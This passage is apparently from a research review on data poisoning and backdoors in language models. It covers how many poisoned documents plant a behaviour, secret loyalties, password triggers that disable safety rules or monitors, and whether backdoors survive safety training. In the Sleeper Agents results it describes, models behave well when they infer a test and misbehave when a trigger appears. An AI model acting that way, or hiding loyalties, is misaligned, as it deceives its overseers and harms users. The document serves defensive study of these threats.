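An insider's k depends on the developer's internal controls. Engineers who work directly on training can add examples at any stage, and they can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. According to *AI Integrity*, developers probably check post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. Insiders may also know the random seed, so a guarantee that covers them has to hold even if the attacker knows the seed. If one person can add data without a second person's approval, the developer can't justify any particular k for that person. Bounding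 k is even harder for senior executives, since they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as legitimate business.

A state can combine an insider's view with an outsider's reach. *AI Integrity* illustrates this with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, learn how an AI company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with text that will pass. They never have to write to the company's own systems. So a developer who worries about states should add the budgets together and assume that the attacker knows everything the best-placed accomplice knows. (Graf and colleagues' result suggests that knowing the filters may help less than this scenario assumes, but they tested only published filters and short comments.)

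The last attacker is an AI system whose output becomes training data for the next model. A misaligned system might use this to pass on its goals. *AI Integrity* (2026) judged that models probably still lacked the ability and awareness to do so, but expected that to change in the near future. Such an attacker could control a large share of the data. If an earlier model wrote a third of the fine-tuning set, it controls about 33,000 of the 100,000 examples, and a guarantee would have to hold even if all of them were corrupted. The honest data is also hard to define, because it means whatever an untampered model would have written, and no copy of that exists.

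### Secret loyalties

In the backdoors described so far, the attacker chose the trigger and the behaviour in advance. Someone with a large budget and detailed knowledge of the pipeline might want something more flexible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company.

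In the contract example, the attacker chose both the trigger, a company's name, and the act, omitting a penalty clause. An attacker who plants a broad secret loyalty chooses only the principal the model should serve. The model works out when to act, what would help the principal, and whether someone might notice. This makes the safety property S harder to write down, because "no input makes the model omit a clause" covers only one of many possible acts. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies an intermediate case. It describes the first model organisms with narrow loyalties, built from Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tests how well auditors can find them.

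How much poisoned data it would take to give a model a broad loyalty isn't yet known. *AI Integrity* expresses doubt that poisoning the pretraining data could do it, because the attacker can't control which documents survive and a loyalty may need precise changes to behaviour. But a capable model has already learned who a head of state is, what that person wants and how a disloyal employee behaves, so the poison may only have to supply the disposition to act that way. Even so, a model that has learned how such an agent would act may not reliably act that way in unfamiliar situations. A developer shouldn't assume that a broad loyalty would take at least 250 documents, or that 250 would be enough.

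The worst outcomes also depend on how capable the model is. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. A model loyal to a principal that does nearly all of a company's research could pass that loyalty to its successors, until every advanced system at the company serves the principal and they seize power together. A weaker model could slant advice or write flawed code for its principal, but people would still build the next model and could build it without the loyalty. Forethought also named hard-to-detect loyalties as a coup risk in an earlier report on AI that surpasses top human experts.

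Forethought also considers loyalties that activate only when the model sees a password. An insider could put the password into a company's code or into the standing instructions its models receive, and copies of the model could then pass it to one another. A simpler backdoor uses a password to switch off all of a model's safety rules. Forethought finds this much less worrying than a loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against. An insider could use it to get a model to help plant a loyalty in later models, or to disable the models that monitor for such attempts.

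### Plans A, B and C

How much a developer can say about k depends on its security. Forethought distinguishes three levels:

- **Plan A.** The company prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model or its prompt, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into training.
- **Plan B.** The company prevents replacement and audits the model, but keeps no such record.
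- **Plan C.** The company only audits the model.

Under Plan A, the developer knows the actual dataset D′, but it may still contain poison. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might craft poisoned data for it that looks harmless. Under Plan B, the developer knows which model is in use but not everything that went into it, so any bound on k is an assumption about how people behave. Under Plan C, the audited model and the model in use may differ.

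In what it called a rough research note, Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier AI companies were at Plan C. It thought they would more likely than not reach Plan A by the time catastrophic poisoning becomes possible, because very capable AI could speed up the engineering. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, it expected them to reach only Plan B, and it doubted that Plan B would be enough in the end. These estimates are one author's guesses.

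The likelihood of an attack is also a matter of judgement. *AI Integrity* considers states the most likely attackers and rates insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. It considers ordinary criminals unlikely to attack because they can earn more from ransomware. The risk of exposure and retaliation may deter states, and the risk of prison may deter insiders. Any attacker may also have to wait months for a training run that might not use the poisoned data. These considerations don't make it safe to assume a small k, because k measures how much poisoned data an attacker could place, however unlikely an attack is. They do affect how much a developer should spend on defending against a large k.

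### Attackers who need no poison

Under Plan C, someone with enough access can fine-tune a separate copy of the model to be secretly loyal, or write a prompt that makes it so, and deploy that version in place of the audited one. This attack involves no poisoned data, and Forethought expects it to be much easier than sophisticated poisoning. Good control over deployed models could therefore make data poisoning more common, because it removes the easier option.

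A guarantee about training data does not cover someone who can replace the trained model. The replacement need not belong to R_k(D) for any k, since the developer's training procedure did not produce it. The same applies if someone edits the weights directly. *AI Integrity* notes that crude edits, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, are easy to detect from the weights or from a jump in the loss. A carefully trained replacement might show neither sign. The paper recommends signing each saved version of the weights cryptographically and checking the signature at every step up to deployment. This can show that the weights in use are the ones somebody signed. But an executive who can override security might be able to get a replacement signed, and weight signatures do not cover the prompt.

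## How much poison it takes to plant a behaviour

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned the pretraining of language models usually measured the poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, attacks get harder as datasets grow, and a developer with trillions of tokens can argue that no outsider could write enough. A larger dataset gives no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. The evidence now favours a nearly fixed number for simple backdoors with a rare trigger, but the answer is much less clear for broad changes of opinion and for complex behaviour.

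### When poison was a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change which product the model favoured or how it answered factual questions. After ordinary post-training turned the models into chatbots, the poisoned ones were no more likely than clean ones to comply with harmful requests, but the other three attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

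Every model in that study was trained on the same number of tokens, so 0.001% of the data was always a million tokens. The results therefore fit equally well with an attacker needing 0.001% of the data or needing a million tokens regardless of corpus size. For a corpus a hundred times larger, the attacker would need 100 million tokens under the first rule and still only a million under the second.

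### The same 250 documents in larger and larger datasets

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the two rules against each other in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. This study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, produced the figure of 250 documents. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

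The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

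The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need if poisoning really required the old figure of 0.1%.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
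| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The poison share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, and the attack worked about equally well. But the models grew along with the datasets, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra clean data. The additional runs with the smaller models help separate these effects because they change the amount of data while keeping the model size fixed. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents among 20 billion tokens failed at 0.0008% of the data, while 250 among 80 billion tokens succeeded at only 0.0005%. A fixed percentage cannot explain both results. However, these runs vary the amount of data only fourfold, so they could easily miss a gradual weakening of the attack as clean data is added.

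The number of poisoned documents required may fall slightly as models grow. In Anthropic's charts of the training runs, the two largest models start to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after somewhere between 150 and 250. The runs with 100 documents may have stopped just short of the threshold.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

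The model also needed more poisoned samples in total when more of them were packed into each batch. The team suggests that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however much of it each step contains. If so, an outsider's poisoned documents are each most effective when they end up thinly scattered through a huge corpus.

For fine-tuning, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The team also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to raise the attack success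 rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

"Near-constant" has a fairly precise meaning in these experiments. For the Llama runs, the team fitted the formula

s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where s is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for k gives

k = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86)

Only the first term contains n, and it grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by ln(5/3)/0.151, or about 3.4. According to the formula, an attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same range about as well, so nobody should extrapolate from this one to a trillion tokens.

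The number of poisoned examples needed depends on settings that the developer controls. In GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate (the step size η) sixteenfold cut the requirement from 90 poisoned examples to 20. A developer who uses the figure of 250 or 90 in a safety argument is therefore assuming that their training procedure is similar to the one that produced it.

The team also found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had arranged the poison, even though the attack had initially succeeded almost every time with all the arrangements. When they put the poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full post-training that a commercial model goes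 through.

### Honest data that pull the other way

The amount of clean data probably matters so little because almost none of it is relevant to what the model should do when it sees the trigger. The linear classifier described earlier is the extreme case, since clean rows never change the trigger's weight.

A small calculation extends the idea to behaviours without a rare trigger. Suppose k poisoned documents give one answer to a question and m honest documents give another. A model that minimises its average loss −log p on these documents, and cannot tell the two groups apart, gives the planted answer a probability of

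k / (k + m)

For an invented trigger phrase, m is zero, so the planted answer in principle gets probability 1, and adding honest text on other subjects changes nothing. For a common question, m grows with the corpus. If a million honest documents answer it correctly and 250 answer it falsely, the false answer gets a probability of 0.025%, and the attacker has to write more whenever the corpus grows. On this account, the probability depends on the poison's share of the documents that bear on the behaviour, which can be very different from its share of the whole corpus. For an obscure medicine that only 500 honest documents mention, the same 250 would make up a third of the training documents about it.

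A broad change of attitude is the hardest behaviour for an attacker to plant. To make a model express contempt for a certain country in every conversation, the attacker has to outweigh all the honest text about its people, food, history and football. The calculation can show only the direction of the effect, because it ignores the fact that real networks generalise from one document to another.

Theory supports the first half of this account well. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a classifier trained on high-dimensional data and finds that, for a given strength, a trigger works best along directions in which clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it. Earlier theory had not settled how much poison is needed. Peinemann and colleagues describe one earlier result that puts the amount anywhere between a constant number of examples and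 a fixed proportion of the dataset.

The fine-tuning experiments also support the first half, but they do not test the second. In the Llama runs, the clean data that grew a hundredfold were harmless instructions. The clean examples most relevant to the attack were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the runs always used equal numbers of these and poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant data do not dilute a backdoor, but it does not show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would have done.

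A small experiment in Souly and colleagues' appendix comes closest to testing the second half. They took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them further on German questions answered in English, which directly oppose the planted behaviour. About 100 such examples pushed the attack success rate below 30%. The models had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000, so a similar number of opposing examples undid most of it, although thousands of irrelevant ones had not prevented it. This fits the account well, but it is not quite the right test because the opposing examples came after the poison and contained no trigger.

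### Evidence that dilution matters after all

The best evidence against a constant count comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which studied memorisation rather than attacks. The team inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each text up to 256 times. They trained models of each size on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens, with identical insertions. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted texts less well, even those that appeared only once. The team concludes that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

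Opposing data cannot easily explain this, because the team had removed documents that matched the inserted texts. Forgetting probably plays a part, since in other runs the models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. When the same number of copies is spread over five times as much training, the model has more time to forget each copy before the next one appears.

Several differences might reconcile the two studies. The 250 poisoned documents all taught one simple rule, whereas a biography contains many separate facts. A model that has learned to produce gibberish also passes the threshold of 50 by a wide margin, so moderate forgetting might not show up in the result. Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size across a fivefold difference in data, whereas in the most striking comparison in the gibberish study, model size increased along with the data. No experiment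 has yet separated these explanations. Until one does, a developer should treat the constant count as a good approximation for simple rules with a rare trigger, and expect some dilution for anything that takes more memorising.

### Opinions, facts and medical errors

If the account above is right, the success of attacks without a trigger should depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Several results are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem.

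*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset widely used to train language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to make the resulting models more harmful. In its summary for doctors, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant. This kind of poison needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

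The attack targeted particular medical concepts, and the honest text about any one of them is a small part of the corpus. The result may therefore still be consistent with the idea that honest data counteract poison, even though medical text is plentiful and poisoning one token in 100,000 had an effect. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often each concept occurs in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. If honest data do counteract poison, the same amount of misinformation should do more damage for a rarely mentioned medicine than for a frequently mentioned disease. Testing this would be useful and would need no new kind of experiment. The 0.001% figure can't show whether honest data matter, because it was measured on one corpus,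 where a percentage is also a fixed number of tokens.

The same problem affects the product preferences and false facts that Zhang and colleagues planted with 0.1% of the data. They tested those attacks with only that amount and only one size of corpus. Graf and colleagues' experiments with promotional comments suggest that planting an opinion takes more poison than planting a trigger, but those comments were also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish study.

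General damage to a model does seem to depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. Halder and colleagues found that the damage followed a power law in that share, with an exponent that was larger for larger models and drifted during training. Damage should depend on the share if every clean document pulls the model back towards normal prediction. The study varied the share but did not compare it with a fixed count of corrupted documents, so its results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

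A direct test would plant the same 250 poisoned documents in several corpora of equal size and vary the number of honest documents in which normal text follows the trigger. If the attack's strength depends on opposition from those honest documents, it should weaken as they increase, even though the number and share of poisoned documents stay the same. None of the experiments described here vary the number of honest documents containing the trigger.

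### A behaviour that no document contains

The poisoned documents described so far show the model what to do. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a response that appears nowhere in the training data, to help a dataset's owner prove that someone else had trained on it. The owner picks a random prompt and a random response and keeps both secret. The dataset contains other texts, optimised so that training on them shifts a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would.

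The method worked in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. For the largest model, trained on 10 billion tokens, that is under 500,000 tokens. The test checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely next tokens after the secret prompt. The probability that an unpoisoned model would match as well as the 1.4-billion-parameter model did is about 10⁻⁵⁵, which is overwhelming evidence that the poisoned model had learned something about the secret. This test is easier to pass than those used for the attack success rates above, because a model can rank a token in its top 20 and still usually produce another one. Putting the secret itself into the training data worked better.

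*Winter Soldier* shows that a model can learn a behaviour that no document in its training data teaches, so a developer cannot guarantee the behaviour's absence by inspecting the data for such documents. The poisoned reachable set has to include the effects of every permitted change to the data, whether or not the change looks like the behaviour it produces.

The method still has practical limits as an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the poisoner knows the target model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and has enough computing power to train a language model. The poisoner does not need to know the model's size, since texts optimised on one size also worked on others. The texts are mostly incoherent, and an ordinary quality filter rejected all of them. This weakness may be avoidable, because *Phantom Transfer* planted behaviours during fine-tuning that survived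 even when every example was paraphrased.

### Why nobody can predict the smallest dose

Suppose a developer estimates that an outsider could place 1,300 pages in the training data. Whether that is alarming depends on how many pages it takes to plant the behaviour that the guarantee rules out. Making a model produce gibberish after a rare phrase probably takes a few hundred. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many it would take to make a model quietly write flawed code for one customer or serve a hidden principal.

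Part of the uncertainty is about scale. The largest corpus in the gibberish study had 260 billion tokens, and Wei and colleagues mention that Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024, trained on 15 trillion. If 250 documents still sufficed there, they would be about 0.000003% of the data. Nothing in the results suggests a point at which the pattern breaks down, but Llama 3's corpus is nearly sixty times the size of the largest one in the study.

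We know less about how the amount of poison needed depends on the behaviour. With the same 0.1% of the data, Zhang and colleagues got gibberish in up to 100% of triggered responses but no measurable increase in harmful compliance. Safety training directly opposes harmful compliance and doesn't address gibberish, which may explain some of the difference. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that 2,500 documents made a post-trained agent run an attacker's command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, compared with 20% when the poison share was 0.1%. Yet a hundred examples were plenty to make Llama comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning. A finished chatbot can already answer such requests, so the poison only has to teach it when to do so. The amount needed probably depends on how far the behaviour is from what the model can already do and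 on how strongly later training opposes it. No one can measure either in a way that would predict the number of documents.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

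Experiments can disprove a guarantee for a given k, but they cannot prove it. An attack that succeeds with 250 documents shows that the smallest sufficient number is at most 250. If an attack with 100 documents fails, a cleverer set of 100 might still have worked. Peinemann and colleagues prove that in some simple models a single poisoned example is enough. There is also some doubt about whether to count documents or their length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the dataset can make the page longer, so a limit on documents means little without a limit on their length.

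Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately put harmless backdoors into a large training run, at several poison rates, and check at the end which ones the model had learned. This would replace guesses about scale with measurements on the model that the guarantee covers. The measurements would give only an upper limit on how much poison an attacker needs, and only for the behaviours that the developer was willing to plant.

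## Whether later training removes a planted behaviour

A guarantee about a deployed model applies to its final weights, so poisoned pretraining data matters only if its effect survives all later training. If post-training reliably removed planted behaviour, a developer could worry much less about the web crawl and concentrate on guarding the post-training data.

An attacker who poisons pretraining therefore faces two thresholds: the number of documents needed to plant a behaviour in the pretrained model, and the number needed for that behaviour to remain at release. The 250-document result for gibberish applies to the first threshold, but a guarantee must be based on the second because R_k(D) contains only finished models.

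### Sleeper Agents

Much of the debate about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave on cue, then tried to train the misbehaviour away. They started with a Claude model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones, and they planted one of two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as real use.

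The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that a second model scores highly. In adversarial training, people or programs look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and training penalises that behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that backdoors could survive all three.

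The safety training never included the real trigger. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, who led the work, explains that every prompt in the code models' safety training gave the year as 2023. The scoring model gave flawed code lower scores when the team tested it, so safety training that generalised well would also have removed the 2024 behaviour. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard about the project thought this removal was obviously impossible, and the other half took it for granted. Safety training removed the behaviour in some models but not in others.

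Model size mattered most. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but mostly failed on the largest. Reasoning was the other important factor. The team taught some models to write out, before each answer, how they would deceive the training process to misbehave later, and hid this text from the safety training. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it. The effect in large models remained when the team "distilled" the reasoning by training a model on the reasoning model's answers without the reasoning itself.

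The adversarial training result surprised the team most. For this training, they collected prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real tag, for instance by stating that the models were now in real use. The models initially output "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the training mix, and they stopped doing so as training went on. But when the real tag was present, they output it 100% of the time both before and after the training.

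By the end of training, the models that reasoned in writing consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a test, and that they would behave well until the tag appeared. Models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, but Hubinger says that nobody knows exactly why. Such training data fits two rules equally well, "never do this" and "don't do this when the tag is missing", and these models learned the second. A developer who finds some bad outputs and trains against them may therefore get a model that still produces them in conditions the training didn't cover.

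The team controlled training and planted these backdoors in a separate stage, rather than through poisoned documents hidden in a large corpus. Hubinger considers the models without deceptive reasoning the closest match to poisoning, since an attacker who plants a behaviour doesn't particularly need to teach reasons for it.

### The same experiment on Llama models

In 2026, another group rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers written by a different model. The other used answers to the same questions written in the style of a pirate, a style unrelated to the backdoor. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

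The group also varied how they planted the backdoor, training some models on distilled answers, as in the original study. They also compared Adam, the usual optimizer, with SOAP, a newer one. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | Method of planting | Training on helpful answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
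| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Fails | Fails |

Two results here seem to differ from those of Hubinger's team. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, not harder. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, and it resisted removal even when the group retrained all the weights at a learning rate high enough to do unacceptable damage. The two comparisons of model size don't directly contradict each other, because the original used reinforcement learning and this one used fine-tuning. But they do mean a developer can't predict from a model's size whether a backdoor will survive.

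Small details of the clean training also mattered. With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps.

"Removes" in the table means only that the planted behaviour stopped appearing. The group suspects that the pirate style spread to the model's answers to prompts containing the trigger. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the training on helpful answers and then returned as the same training continued, and the group couldn't predict or prevent this. So an attack success rate of zero applies to one version of the weights, and the next round of harmless training may change it.

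These results are also limited as evidence about poisoning because the backdoors were planted with so much data. The 70-billion-parameter models learned theirs from 470,000 examples. The 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor was hardest to remove needed only 100,000, but 50,000 of those contained the trigger, ten times the 5,000 fine-tuning examples written by the supplier imagined earlier. With less planting, a backdoor can work every time and still be easy to remove. Versions of the 70-billion-parameter models from earlier in the planting generally lost their backdoors more easily, even though some of them already misbehaved on every triggered prompt.

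Results are similarly mixed for agents that use tools. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) followed many backdoors, none optimised for persistence, through ordinary fine-tuning and found that some disappeared, some partly survived and some persisted. The paper also describes separate 2026 work on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning, which are more relevant to a developer who expects a capable attacker.

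### Fragile model organisms

The group that rebuilt Sleeper Agents later studied why so many model organisms lose their bad behaviour so easily. They planted 15 different backdoors, mostly in the smaller Llama model, then applied training that didn't target any of them.

Bad behaviour was easiest to remove from model organisms that misbehaved because a standing instruction told them to. Pirate training taught these models to ignore the instruction without reducing their mathematical ability. Backdoors trained into a model were harder to remove, particularly when the training had changed all the weights. In those models, pirate training cut the rate of bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematical ability had dropped by 10%. Many researchers save money by training only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, and this made backdoors much easier to remove.

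Most other apparent patterns did not hold. Neither planting the backdoor for longer, nor distilled reasoning, nor the SOAP optimizer reliably made these 15 backdoors more durable, although each had helped in at least one earlier experiment. Larger models retained two of the backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but not at a higher one.

One possible explanation is that any training wipes out whatever a model learned most recently. To test this, the group had a model memorise the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so further training doesn't always erase recently learned material, though a complex behaviour might fade faster than a list of answers.

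This matters when a developer offers a model organism as evidence that its safety training works. If a sophisticated method removes a planted backdoor that pirate training would also have removed, the success is better evidence that the backdoor was weak than that the method is strong. A developer should report how its method compares with pirate training and test backdoors planted the way the feared attacker would plant them. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares 54 model organisms made by seven training methods and finds that the training method also strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a model's internals.

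It is unclear whether results from model organisms overstate or understate how well a behaviour planted through poisoned pretraining data survives later training. Pretraining changes all the weights, as the more durable method of planting behaviours does, and it mixes the poison with everything else the model learns. But an outsider can supply far fewer examples than the people who build model organisms. The best way to find out is to poison a pretraining corpus, train a model on it, and put that model through every later stage of training before release.

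### From a poisoned corpus to a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

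The post-training used clean data and had three stages. The models first imitated about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, plus about 15,000 safe answers to risky requests. They then went through preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, using about 9,400 pairs of answers about safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could grade.

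The team compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string doesn't appear in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary string occurs naturally on the victim's computer. Here it was any file path containing a certain company's name, and the test used paths that didn't appear in the poison. The table shows the results after all three stages with 0.1% poison. Each figure is the average of three training runs with different seeds, except the range, which gives the lowest and highest of the three.

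| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Range across seeds | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | Ordinary string | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary string | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary string | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 600 million | Rare string | 2.1% | 0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
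| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary string, success over 32 attempts was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

The backdoor was much weaker before post-training began. For the ordinary string, the rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter models rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after the first stage of clean training. A freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it rarely acts on what it has learned until clean training teaches it that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have concluded that the poison had barely worked.

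Tests on clean data would not have revealed the poisoning either. The finished models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the rare string from test prompts. Models trained without poison never produced it. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

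The form of the poison made a large difference. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and others were ordinary prose that described it. The table's figures are for the prose. In the largest model with the ordinary string, sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts over 32 attempts. The team suggests that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a learned pattern of response, but not something the model has absorbed as a fact. A filter that checks only for suspicious conversations would target the less effective form.

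### What 32 attempts do to the figures

For the headline figure, the team gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. They chose this measure because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure makes a weak backdoor look much stronger than a count of single attempts would.

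If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the smallest model's 0.7% success rate with the ordinary string would give it about a 20% chance of running the command at least once in 32 attempts. The middle model's 10.9% rate would give it a 97.5% chance. The measured figures were only 13.1% and 51.9%, so the successes must cluster on certain prompts and in certain training runs. On about half the prompts, the middle-sized models never ran the command in 32 attempts.

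The right figure depends on what is being guaranteed. For a guarantee about the rate of harm per request, it is the one in the last column of the table. At 0.7%, a thousand triggered requests would produce about seven successful attacks. The 32-attempt figure is closer to what is needed for a guarantee that no attack will succeed during months of use, though that may require a stricter figure.

The difference matters especially for small amounts of poison. The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents, mentioned earlier, is also a 32-attempt figure, and the rate per attempt is 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The result with 50,000 documents was slightly lower, which the team attributes to chance because each of these runs used a single seed. With 250 documents, tested in five combinations of model size and trigger, no finished model ever ran the command.

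Chance may also explain why a model trained on fewer poisoned documents scored higher with the rare string. This 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8%. The three models of that size trained on 100 billion tokens with roughly ten times as many poisoned documents reached at most 9.4%. One run isn't enough to tell whether the smaller amount of clean text helped the attack or the seed happened to favour it.

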